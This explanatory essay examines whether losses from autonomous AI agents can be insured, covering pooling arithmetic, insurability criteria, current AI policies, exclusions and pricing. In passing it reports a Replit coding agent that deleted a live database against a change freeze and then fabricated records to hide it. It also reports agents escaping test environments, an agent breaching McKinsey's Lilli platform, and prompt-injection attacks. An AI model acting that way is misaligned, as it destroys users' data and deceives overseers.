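# Is harm from autonomous AI agents an insurable risk?

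## What makes a risk insurable, and what harm from AI agents is to be insured?

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer accepts a fixed payment, the premium, and promises to pay for a loss that may or may not happen. Businesses buy it against fires, accidents, lawsuits and computer break-ins. Insurers now also have to decide whether and how to cover losses caused by AI agents, which are AI systems that work towards a goal by taking actions, such as placing orders or changing software, with little or no human supervision. Broadly, a risk is insurable when an insurer can cover it profitably at a price buyers will accept. Whether harm from AI agents is insurable depends on how the losses arise, how large they get, and how often they hit many firms at once.

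### A pool of 1,000 firms

Suppose there are 1,000 deployers, meaning firms that use an AI agent in their own business or product. Each has a 1% chance every year of a $1 million loss caused by its agent, and one firm's loss does not affect the chance of another's. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) On average, a single firm has no loss in 99 years out of 100, but the loss in the remaining year may put it out of business. An insurer that covers all 1,000 firms can expect ten claims a year, totaling $10 million.

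The actual bill will vary from year to year, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far results stray from their average) of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1 claims, or about $3.1 million. In roughly seven years out of ten, the insurer will pay between $7 million and $13 million. If the pool grows to 100,000 deployers, the expected bill rises a hundredfold, to $1 billion, but the standard deviation rises only tenfold, to about $31 million, so it falls from 31% of the expected bill to 3%. By the law of large numbers, the total becomes steadier relative to its mean as a pool of independent risks grows.

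Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, called this the insurance company's paradox, since the company becomes more stable by taking on other people's uncertainty. Berliner, who worked at Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), set a looser condition than the textbook case. A new policy helps whenever it lowers the standard deviation of the insurer's results relative to its premium income, so the new risk need not be identical to the others or wholly independent of them.

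The premium has three parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital

The expected loss is $10,000 per deployer. Expenses include inspecting applicants and checking claims. *Some Aspects of the Economics of Catastrophe Risk Insurance* (Gollier, 2005) puts these costs at up to 30% of the premium in lines like car insurance. Capital is the money the insurer holds in reserve for bad years. To pay every claim in 199 years out of 200, the insurer in the example must be able to cover 19 claims, which takes $9 million more than the $10 million it expects to pay. If investors want 10% a year for tying up that extra money, the capital cost is $900 per policy. With expenses at 30% of the premium, each deployer pays $10,900 ÷ 0.7, or about $15,600. In the pool of 100,000, the capital cost drops to around $80 per policy.

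*Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) includes a loading for random variation in claims and another for the chance that the insurer has misjudged the probability of a loss. A larger pool reduces the random variation but does not correct a wrong estimate. If the insurer assumes a 1% chance of loss and the true chance is 2%, claims will average twice the expected level however many policies it sells.

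The premium also depends on how losses are distributed, even when the average loss is the same. If each of the 1,000 deployers instead faces a 0.01% chance of a $100 million loss, the expected loss is still $10,000 each. But the insurer pays nothing in about nine years out of ten and at least $100 million in the other. To cover its claims in 199 years out of 200, it needs $90 million in capital on top of the expected claims. The capital cost rises from $900 to $9,000 per policy, and the premium from $15,600 to about $27,000.

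A firm might pay $15,600 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000 because a large loss would harm it more than the expected figure reflects. In the standard theory that Gollier sets out, willingness to pay for cover rises with the square of the size of the risk, while transaction costs rise only in proportion to it, so small losses are not worth insuring. When the insurer's loading depends only on the expected payout, the best contract has a deductible, which is an amount the buyer bears before the insurer pays anything, and full cover above it.

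### The tests of insurability

Plenty of risks do not behave like this pool. Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks* gave the conditions that insurance economists still use to sort them. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, count eight:

- randomness of the loss
- maximum possible loss
- average loss per event
- loss exposure, which requires that losses come often enough
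- information asymmetry, or how much the buyer knows that the insurer does not
- the premium
- cover limits
- compatibility with public policy

Biener and colleagues get nine from the same book, because they list legal restrictions separately.

Leung and colleagues then reduce the eight to six, which the following sections use. The table matches the six to Berliner's headings and to the pool of 1,000.

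| Criterion | Headings from Berliner | In the pool of 1,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance occurrence | Randomness | No deployer brings about its own loss or knows that it is coming |
| Measurable odds and size | Average loss, loss exposure | The insurer has good grounds for the 1% and the $1 million |
| Independence | Randomness, in part | A loss at one firm leaves the odds at the others unchanged |
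| Bounded largest loss | Maximum possible loss, cover limits | No claim exceeds $1 million |
| A premium both sides accept | Premium | $15,600 pays the insurer's costs, and deployers will buy at that price |
| No intentional loss or moral hazard | Public policy, information asymmetry | Deployers stay as careful as they were before they bought cover |

Moral hazard is the tendency of policyholders to take less care once someone else will pay for their losses. Adverse selection, which usually accompanies it, is the tendency of the riskiest firms to buy the most insurance. Adverse selection is not listed separately among the six criteria, but it does similar damage and fits best with moral hazard.

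Insurers sometimes cover risks that fail one of these tests. Gollier points out that Lloyd's of London once accepted the risk that someone would capture the Loch Ness monster, and that ordinary insurers covered the Ariane V satellite launcher when no data on it existed. Yet nobody sells cover against divorce or a missed promotion, though both are common enough for the law of large numbers to apply. Gollier prefers an economic definition, in which a risk is uninsurable if no transfer of it would leave both buyer and insurer better off, and partly uninsurable if they can carry out only some of the transfers that would. Insurability is then a matter of degree, and it can also change. Berliner argued that an insurer that selects its risks well frees up capacity, which it can use to cover new risks that nobody has experience with.

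In two attempts to grade AI risks, the results depended heavily on what was graded. Leung and colleagues scored each peril separately. Hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, meets all six of their criteria. Biased output meets three and partly meets the others. "Shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval, fails on intent. The failure of a model provider that many firms rely on does not meet the criteria for independence, bounded loss and premium. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) scored generative AI as a whole in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a study for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They considered the worst obstacles to be the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry.

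The gap between the two gradings is smaller than it looks, because a hallucination at one firm is a modest event, while a score for the whole technology has to account for its worst failures. Neither grading is a measurement, since Leung and colleagues rely on insurers' public statements about their products, and Jia and colleagues call their own evaluation inherently subjective. Still, the comparison is a good reason to distrust any single verdict on "AI risk".

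### What counts as an AI agent

There is no agreed legal or technical definition of an AI agent. The most useful definition for insurance comes from a request for public comment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which described agent systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems or environments. According to the news site MeriTalk, the request covered only systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself".

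Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, turns this into a test for underwriters, the people who decide whether to offer cover and at what price. He separates information risk, which comes from what a system tells people, from action risk, which comes from what it does. A chatbot that only answers questions may well get its owner sued, but it changes nothing in the world until a person acts on the answer. A model that ranks job applicants is not an agent unless it also triggers the rejections. Simple office automation is not an agent either, because it alters records by fixed rules and may involve no AI.

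Between the chatbot and the robot Zhu sets out a scale of five levels:

1. Assistants, such as chatbots and coding helpers, produce text or code and have no authority beyond the conversation.
2. Copilots with tools look things up and prepare actions, but a person approves any decision that matters.
3. Autonomous digital agents browse websites, make transactions, change files and write to outsiders by themselves.
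4. Multi-agent systems consist of several specialised agents that divide a task and delegate parts of it to one another.
5. Physical agents, which Zhu calls cyber-physical, control things like robots, vehicles, medical devices and industrial plant.

Zhu wants insurers to treat the degree of autonomy as a leading factor in pricing, because it affects both how often claims arise and how large they are. The same model may be a modest risk as a drafting tool and a serious one inside a payment system. But his scale mixes how freely a system acts with what it can access. It ranks an agent that adjusts the heating in an office building above one that moves money between bank accounts, and it is hard to believe that the heating agent could always do more damage. His more practical advice is to ask what authority the firm has delegated, which steps need approval, and which systems the agent may modify.

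Agents are unusual because they pursue goals as well as act on the world. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems that take high-level instructions in ordinary language, form plans and then act. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market, and the co-authors include insurers, academics and staff of AI companies.) Conventional business software typically does the same thing each time, within a purpose that its makers fixed in advance. An agent is given a goal and works out how to reach it, so it may use means that nobody specified. An underwriter can find out what a payroll program will do, but for an agent it is more useful to ask what it could do with the access it has. Jia and colleagues note that when a system acts without direct human instruction, it can be hard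 to trace the cause of a loss and to say whether the developer, deployer or user should be held responsible.

### How agents fail

Trout and colleagues sort the failures into four types. One type is reliability failures, which are lapses in tasks that the system usually handles. For example, Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. By Zhu's test, that chatbot was an assistant, not an agent. An agent with access to the payment system could have sent out the refunds itself, to more than one customer.

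In an alignment failure, the system pursues something other than what its developer or customer intended. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then fabricated about 4,000 records to cover this up. The case is a fair example of goal-directed harm because nobody had asked the agent to do either.

Security failures occur when an attacker exploits an opening created by an agent's autonomy or its access to tools. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in a web page or an email and the agent treats it as an instruction. AI can also carry out the attack. In one incident, an autonomous agent exploited a flaw in Lilli, an internal AI platform with more than 40,000 users at the consultancy McKinsey. Within two hours, the agent could read and alter the platform's database, including the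 instructions that govern how Lilli behaves.

Interaction failures emerge when agents deal with one another. In an experiment that Trout and colleagues cite, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. But they agreed with each other without checking independently, and became too confident in the safety of the system they were overseeing.

The list omits tasks that agents cannot do at all, on the argument that firms do not deploy agents for such work. It also does not show how often each mechanism causes harm. Of the four examples, only Air Canada's ended with a court ordering a payment, and the last one harmed nobody.

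### Whose loss it is

When the Replit agent deleted the database, the business that depended on the data suffered a first-party loss, meaning damage to the policyholder's own property, data or operations. If the business had sued Replit and won, Replit would have had a liability loss, meaning money it legally owes to someone else. Insurers treat the two differently, even when both come from one event. Biener and colleagues show the same split in cyber insurance, where first-party sections cover losses such as lost profit, data restoration and extortion payments, and third-party sections cover legal claims over leaked personal information or damage to other people's systems.

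A first-party policy covers any loss of the kind it describes, but liability insurance also requires a legal duty. If the law holds nobody responsible for a harm, the victim bears it and no liability insurer pays. This limits how much liability insurance can make firms more careful, since an insurer has little reason to worry about harm for which it will never receive a claim.

The claims a policyholder faces also depend on its place in the supply chain. Model providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supply the general-purpose models on which many agents run. Other developers build products on those models, and deployers use the products. Zhu expects those who build and sell AI to face claims over defective design and poor performance. Deployers are more likely to face claims that they used an agent where they should not have, or failed to supervise it. Jia and colleagues observe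 that the makers of generative AI models usually disclaim liability in their contracts, which leaves it with the business that serves the customer.

For pooling, the main difference between deployers and leading model providers is how many there are. Trout and colleagues confine most of their proposals to deployers and smaller developers because there are enough of them for a pool to work. An insurer that covered every leading model provider would still have far fewer policyholders than the pool of 1,000.

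### Three bands of loss

The harm to be insured falls into three bands, and each needs its own verdict.

Routine losses happen at one firm, are unconnected to losses elsewhere, and are small enough for one insurer to pay. For example, an agent might order the wrong goods or send a client's file to a stranger. The pool of 1,000 describes losses of this kind. Zhu compares them to the steady claims that insurers already handle for technology companies and professional firms.

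Shared-cause losses hit many firms at once because of a single source, such as a flaw in a model they all use. The closest precedent Trout and colleagues offer is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which they say cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Because these losses are not independent, the law of large numbers gives insurers much less protection.

Private insurers cannot carry catastrophic losses. Trout and colleagues put the threshold at about $50 billion and give AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss of human control over AI as examples. They estimate US losses at roughly $150 billion from the September 11 attacks and $20 trillion from the COVID-19 pandemic. The threshold is rough, and the same report expects catastrophes in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. The report uses "catastrophe" more broadly than this section does, since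 insurers commonly apply the word to losses from a few hundred million dollars upwards.

The bands classify events rather than individual claims, and each of the four types of failure can fall into more than one band. Suppose an agent deletes a database and causes $1 million in damage. If this happens to one firm, the loss is routine. If the same faulty model causes it at 5,000 firms on the same day, each firm's claim is part of a $5 billion shared-cause loss. With more than 50,000 firms, the total passes the $50 billion mark.

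## Which losses from AI agents do insurers cover and exclude today?

A deployer may have cover for AI losses without having bought AI insurance. If its agent causes a loss and its existing policies neither mention nor exclude AI, an insurer may have to pay under one of them. Insurers call this silent cover. Affirmative cover names AI losses and includes a price for them, while an exclusion removes them from a policy. At the end of 2026 the market contains all three, sometimes for the same kind of loss.

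### Silent cover and the cyber precedent

Silent cover is bad for both sides because the insurer collects no premium for the risk and the buyer learns whether it is insured only after a loss. Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers' exposure to AI agents is largely unpriced and falls under older kinds of policy. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, in which one in five insurance professionals said that their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. The figure does not show how many of those clients made a claim, or whether any insurer paid.

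The usual comparison is with silent cyber cover, where ordinary property and liability policies covered hacking and data breaches that nobody had priced. According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, insurers realised this about twenty years ago and responded with exclusions and a new line of dedicated cyber policies. The change was slow. Leung and colleagues date the concept of silent cyber to the aftermath of NotPetya, a destructive malware outbreak in 2017. Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, then required property reinsurance contracts to explicitly cover or exclude cyber losses by 2020. Lyons sees the same pattern repeating faster with AI.

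A dispute over silent cyber is usually about whether a computer attack caused a loss such as a fire or a factory shutdown. With AI, the parties may disagree about whether the system caused the loss, was a tool that somebody misused, was the product that failed, or was only incidental. Each answer can point to a different policy. An invented legal citation may look like professional negligence, while a fake video of a chief executive asking for a bank transfer may look like crime.

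### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues graded individual perils against the six criteria of insurability and also mapped which insurers take which risks. They listed 55 threats, mostly from published security catalogs, including prompt injection, rogue agents and deepfake fraud. They then paired each threat with 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative products, six older types of policy and six exclusions. Three people separately coded all 1,430 pairings as affirmative, silent, excluded or no public position. They used the same evidence, which language models helped to find. When they couldn't settle a disagreement by discussion, they chose the more cautious code.

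The coders found no public position for 969 pairings of product and threat, often because the product has nothing to do with the threat. They marked the other 461 as affirmative (243, or 53%), silent (127, or 28%) or excluded (91, or 20%). These percentages are shares of pairings, not of premiums or money at risk. The threats also overlap. Direct and indirect prompt injection almost always occur together in a claim, but the study counts them separately. Ten of the 55 threats come from a single list of weaknesses in "skills", the add-ons that give agents new abilities.

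From the codes, Leung and colleagues derive four tiers:

1. Several insurers offer affirmative cover for hallucination, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information, biased output and model drift, which is the gradual loss of accuracy as the world departs from a model's training data.
2. Silent exposure predominates for threats such as attacks that run up a firm's computing bill, and hidden instructions in the description of a tool that an agent uses.
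3. Some insurers actively exclude perils that others cover.
4. Three cases fall outside conventional insurance, each for its own reason: false claims by a company about its use of AI, the failure of a model provider that many firms rely on, and the "lethal trifecta".

The combination of abilities that matters most for agents is what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": reading private data, taking in content from untrusted sources and sending messages to the outside world. An attacker who plants instructions in that content can make the agent send the data out. No product in the study explicitly covers or excludes this combination. Leung and colleagues think the first remedy is to remove one of the three abilities, and that insurers should check an agent's configuration before they offer cover.

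The study's main limitation is that it codes public statements, not contracts or paid claims. If a product page listed hallucination, the coders marked it as covered, regardless of the policy's terms. The 53% is therefore an upper bound, as Leung and colleagues acknowledge, and a count based on policy wording would be substantially lower. In a companion study, the same team compared the map with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found little relation between what insurers cover and which incidents occur. Seven products covered model drift, for which the team found no incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent peril. Perhaps insurers began with the risks they could measure. Public incident records probably also miss drift, since a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news.

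### What the new policies pay for

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold the oldest of these products, aiSure, since 2018. It usually pays out when an AI model performs poorly. Munich Re examines how a company built its model, estimates from past results how likely the model is to fall short, and bases the premium on that estimate. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes several versions: one backs a guarantee that an AI vendor gives its customers, another covers a company's own losses when its model underperforms, and a third covers lawsuits, for example over discrimination. Munich Re advertises that its AI cover requires "no legal liability element", so a buyer need not wait for a court to find someone at fault.

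Mosaic, a specialist insurer, sells a version to AI vendors with a limit of €15 million. It pays when a system misses an accuracy target that the vendor and its customer had agreed, according to The Royal Gazette. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* adds that outages, data breaches and negligent deployment still fall under the vendor's other policies.

Armilla writes policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, and its main product is liability insurance. *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists six kinds of loss, including financial loss from model errors, leaks of private data through a model's output, damage to other people's property, and "AI agent mistakes". An earlier announcement, Armilla (2026), described agent mistakes as claims over incorrect decisions, improper use of tools and failures in escalation. The limit is $25 million a year in total for each policyholder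 and $5 million for each model. Apart from regulatory investigations, the listed losses are all claims by outsiders, so a deployer whose agent damages only the deployer's own business would need other insurance.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its insurance to a technical standard, AIUC-1. The company tests agents by trying to make them fail, leak data or act dangerously, and bases the price partly on the results. Fortune (2025) reported that the policies cover both vendors and their customers when an agent causes harm, such as when a sales agent exposes customers' personal details. Leung and colleagues give the coverage limit as $50 million, twice Armilla's. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to obtain a policy under the standard. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification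 involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, and that the policy covers what the agents do once ElevenLabs' customers have deployed them.

Testudo, another firm that writes on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, covers legal costs and damages when outsiders bring claims over AI-generated output. Its limit is $9.25 million, according to Coverager's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity with Atrium and QBE*. The focus on output suits chatbots better than agents, because an insurer and its customer could disagree about whether a command to delete a file counts as output. AXA XL instead adds generative AI losses to its cyber cover, through an endorsement (an amendment to a standard policy) that it introduced in October 2024.

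Insurers are still adding AI coverage for small businesses. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability insurance for them in March 2026. In November, the cyber insurer Cowbell followed with a separate policy for AI agents, aimed at losses that ordinary cyber and general liability policies omit (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

All these limits fall within the range of routine losses. Even AIUC's $50 million limit is only a thousandth of the $50 billion at which Trout and colleagues start to call a loss catastrophic. A policy limit also caps only what the insurer pays one policyholder, not its total payout if thousands claim at once.

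AIUC sells agent insurance and also supplies much of the research on this market. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. In a separate essay, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) states that he finished the research before he joined AIUC and that AIUC did not pay for it. AIUC benefits if readers conclude that older policies have gaps and that affirmative cover can fill them. That conclusion may still be right, and Leung and colleagues, who declare no financial interest in the insurers they studied, also find large gaps. The forecast by Trout and colleagues that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 is more doubtful. It would take at least a twentyfold increase on AIUC's present limit, and they say it depends on coordination across the industry.

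The certification also involves a conflict of interest. AIUC wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that depends on them. Critics have compared this to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would suffer if certified agents caused losses. But AIUC, like Armilla and Testudo, is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while other insurers carry most or all of the risk. Bad results would damage AIUC's reputation and might drive away its backers, which gives it a real incentive to avoid losses, but a weaker one than if it paid the claims itself.

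### Exclusions

Most US general liability insurers build their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. These policies pay when a business injures people, damages their property or harms them in other ways, such as defamation. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional endorsements that exclude generative AI from this coverage. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes a third form, CG 35 08, for injury and damage under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

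CG 40 47 defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-based learning system or model trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. An agent that runs on a language model would seem to fit this definition even when the harm comes from something it did. The words "arising out of" are harder to apply. If an agent drafts a press release, an employee rewrites half of it, and a competitor sues for defamation, the insurer can argue that the claim arose out of generative AI and the policyholder can argue that it didn't. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* advises buyers to ask whether their policy defines "caused by AI" or leaves the insurer to decide after a claim is made. Leung and colleagues marked the ISO forms as excluding only three of their 55 threats, but warned that a literal reading would exclude many more.

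W. R. Berkley, a large US commercial insurer, went further in late 2025 by filing a form called PC 51380 for three kinds of policy: directors' and officers' liability, errors and omissions (claims over faulty professional work) and fiduciary liability. Leung and colleagues count 39 threats that the form excludes. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, quotes Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, which applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The exclusion applies no matter who used the AI, so a firm could lose its cover because a supplier relied on an agent. Berkley has made a separate filing for general liability.

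It is unclear how many insurers use these exclusions. Ross (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that AIG, Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI. Leung and colleagues add Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia to the list. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, has seen more and more insurers file to use the ISO forms and expects them to start using the forms soon. But a filing only gives an insurer the option, so it is weak evidence of how many customers have lost cover. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies by November 2026.

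Cyber insurers, by contrast, were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions, Reuters reported in August 2026. The story, published by Claims Journal as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), drew on eight executives at major companies and on analysts. It followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems, without reported damage. The head of cyber at QBE, an Australian insurer, described AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". QBE said it still pays under a cyber policy when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

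The two accounts largely concern different policies. Cyber insurers already cover computer failures and attacks, so AI changes a risk they know, whereas general liability insurers never meant to cover software. Still, clarifying a policy can remove cover. Reuters also found that some insurers were discussing exclusions for losses from a single model failing at many firms, and that some might classify a costly decision by an agent working as designed as a non-cyber event, which would affect the buyer much as an exclusion would.

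### An agent deletes a database

Suppose a software company runs an agent that maintains its customers' databases, and a customer has given the agent permission to change and delete records. The agent deletes that customer's whole database, although nobody has attacked the system or stolen a password. The customer spends $400,000 on restoring its data, loses $600,000 in sales, and sues the software company for $1 million. The table shows how the software company's possible policies might apply. These are only estimates, because a real claim would depend on the policy's wording.

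| The software company's policy | Would it pay? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Doubtful | Whether cover requires a security event, such as unauthorised access |
| Technology errors and omissions | Quite likely | Whether the policy has an AI exclusion, and what the company promised its customer |
| General liability | Probably not | Standard US forms do not treat electronic data as tangible property, with or without CG 40 47 |
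| Performance guarantee | Only by coincidence | Whether the agent also missed its accuracy target |
| Separate AI liability | Probably | Whether the policy covers this agent, and how it defines an agent's mistake |

Most cyber policies are written for losses caused by a specific security event, but here the agent used access that the customer had deliberately given it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, told Reuters that the harder cases are those with "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use". Armilla sells a product for those cases, which gives him a commercial interest in stressing them, but Chubb, which sells cyber insurance, also advises buyers to check what counts as a "security failure" when AI contributes to a loss. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes one category of AI loss that is not a cyber incident and may fall under technology errors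 and omissions, general liability or no policy at all.

A performance guarantee is a poor fit because it covers how often an agent fails, not how badly. Suppose an agent is guaranteed to complete 99% of tasks correctly, and in a month of 10,000 tasks it makes 40 errors, one of which is the deletion. Its accuracy is 99.6%, so the insurer owes nothing. Some liability policies may have the same problem. In Armilla's illustration of an agent claim, a procurement agent's accuracy falls below an agreed figure and it sends orders to the wrong suppliers. If a policy requires such a drop in accuracy for every agent claim, it might not cover a single disastrous mistake.

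In February 2026, Armilla and the insurer Chaucer launched a joint arrangement, Vanguard AI, to settle such questions in advance. Armilla's policy covers losses from agent actions where no cyber event has occurred, with a limit of $25 million or more. Chaucer's policy remains the first to pay for breaches, outages and liability for technology services, with a cyber limit of $10 million. The deletion looks like a loss for Armilla's policy, but it also took down the customer's system, and maintaining the database was a technology service. The arrangement divides mixed claims by type of harm, so both policies might contribute. The buyer would not have to wait while two unrelated insurers argued over which should pay.

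If the customer had run the agent itself instead, it would have nobody to sue, and a liability policy would not help. It would need first-party insurance, either a cyber policy that pays to restore data after an accident or something like Munich Re's cover for a company's own losses. The customer could also bear the loss if its contract with the software company validly disclaimed the company's responsibility for what the agent did. The company would then owe nothing, and neither would its liability insurer.

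### How much buyers want cover

Businesses say they want this insurance. Jia and colleagues report a survey of 600 people who make or influence decisions about corporate insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Interest was greatest in the US and China, among medium and large firms, and in technology and finance. Respondents worried most about cybersecurity, followed by claims from customers or partners, then disruption to their own operations. Firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious failures were more interested, which Jia and colleagues read as a possible sign of adverse selection.

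The survey asked about generative AI in general, not agents, and saying yes did not commit a firm to paying. The 10% is also hard to interpret. For a firm that now spends $40,000 a year on insurance, it would be an extra $4,000, about a quarter of the $15,600 premium in the pool of 1,000 deployers. Some firms would no doubt pay far more, but the survey does not show that most would accept the price an insurer needs to charge.

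### Why an exclusion is weak evidence

An insurer may exclude a peril because it thinks nobody can insure it, lacks the staff to assess it, prefers to sell the cover separately, or wants to stop including it in a policy priced for other risks. Leung and colleagues therefore treat exclusions as a choice about the structure of the market. They count eight affirmative products that cover hallucination, which Berkley's wording would exclude, so an exclusion does not prove that a risk is uninsurable.

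Insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies partly so that they could price it elsewhere, and Munich Re estimates that the separate cyber market was worth nearly $15 billion a year by 2025. AI exclusions are also creating a separate market, on a small scale. Testudo designed its product with the coming general liability exclusions in mind, and Cowbell's new policy is for losses that standard policies leave out.

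The sale of a policy is weak evidence that a risk is insurable. When Leung and colleagues finished their study in mid-2026, Armilla and AIUC had been writing affirmative cover for less than two policy years, and no insurer had published claims records for any such product. An insurer can charge too little for a long time before its losses reveal the mistake, and low coverage limits help it afford to experiment. Under Gollier's stricter test, a risk is insurable only if some transfer of it would benefit both sides. The failure of a shared model provider comes closest to being uninsurable by that test, since Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses it would cause across many insurers' customers.

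## Can the risk be priced without a history of claims?

Insurers usually set prices based on what similar policies have cost them in the past, but they have almost no such record for AI agents. In the pool of 1,000 deployers, the insurer knew that each firm had a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, but a real insurer has to estimate both numbers.

### How many claims an insurer needs

Actuaries have a rule, the classical credibility standard, for deciding when an insurer has enough claims of its own to rely on them alone. A common version asks for a 90% chance that the observed claim frequency falls within 5% of the true one. If claims arrive independently, the standard deviation of their number is roughly the square root of the expected number, n, and 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations. So the insurer needs

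1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n, which gives n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

The pool produces ten claims a year, so it would need 108 years to meet the strict standard. An insurer that can accept an error of 20% needs only 68 claims, or just under seven years. These figures account only for how often claims occur. If the size of claims also varies, with a standard deviation twice the average claim, the strict standard rises to about 5,400 claims.

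In practice, actuaries give a short claims record partial weight, equal to √(claims ÷ 1,082), and put the remaining weight on another estimate. After one year the pool's ten claims get a weight of about 10%, and after five years its 50 claims get about 21%. At the first renewal, about 90% of the weight therefore has to go to an estimate based on something other than the pool's own claims.

An insurer learns much faster from a larger pool. With 100,000 deployers and 1,000 claims a year, it would meet the strict standard in 13 months. Insurers could get closer to that by combining their records, as Trout and colleagues recommend. They point out that US antitrust law already allows insurers to pool claims data, under the McCarran-Ferguson Act. But insurers are reluctant to share because each hopes its own data will give it an advantage. Major cyber insurers did not form a data-sharing partnership,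 CyberAcuView, until 2021.

Even a long record without losses can leave an insurer unsure how to price rare, large ones. If the true chance of a loss were 0.3% a year, 1,000 policy-years would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). So after 1,000 clean policy-years, an insurer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. That is useful when each loss costs $1 million, because it limits the expected loss to about $3,000 per firm a year. But in the version of the pool with $100 million losses, the true chance was 0.01%, and the same record would be consistent with a rate 30 times higher. The expected loss could then be as high as $300,000 per firm a year, when it is really $10,000.

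### Agents change faster than claims arrive

All of this assumes that the 1% stays the same while the insurer collects its data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Trout and colleagues report that, as of April 2026, this length was doubling roughly every four months for coding agents. At that pace, it would grow eightfold over a one-year policy and about 500-fold in the three years the pool needs to produce 30 claims.

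The length of the tasks an agent can complete doesn't measure how often it causes losses. An agent that can handle longer tasks may well make fewer mistakes on short ones, but a firm gives different work, and probably more access, to an agent that can work alone for a day than to an earlier one that can manage only an hour. Claims involving the earlier agent therefore reflect a different exposure.

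Claims data also arrive late. Lawsuits often end months or years after the event, and Trout and colleagues estimate that the data can take a year or more to affect an insurer's pricing. By then, the policyholder may have changed models or connected its agent to new systems, so an insurer that waits for a long record will have precise data about outdated agents.

Data on how much an incident costs stays useful for longer than data on how often incidents happen. A leaked customer file costs about the same whether an employee or an agent leaked it, so insurers can estimate the cost from decades of ordinary claims. This works less well for the largest losses. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are getting more expensive. They contrast the refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot with a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that blames false statements in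 Google's AI search results for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Neither case involves an agent, but the worst losses from agents could plausibly grow in the same way as agents are given more authority.

### What the public record contains

Public databases of AI incidents are growing, but they were not built for insurers. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies on press coverage and voluntary submissions. Trout and colleagues say such databases rarely if ever include the exact cost of an incident. The databases also miss quiet failures, in which an agent keeps running normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

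Lawsuits are closer to what a liability insurer needs, though counts of them vary widely by source. Trout and colleagues took 415 entries from a litigation database at George Washington University, removed duplicates and cases that didn't involve generative or frontier AI, and were left with 173 filed from 2023 to 2025. They also cite a count of about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140% from 2024. Neither count is limited to agents, and the 173 include copyright disputes. Many cases settle privately. Even if all 173 were valid claims against deployers, they would be less than a sixth of the 1,082 claims.

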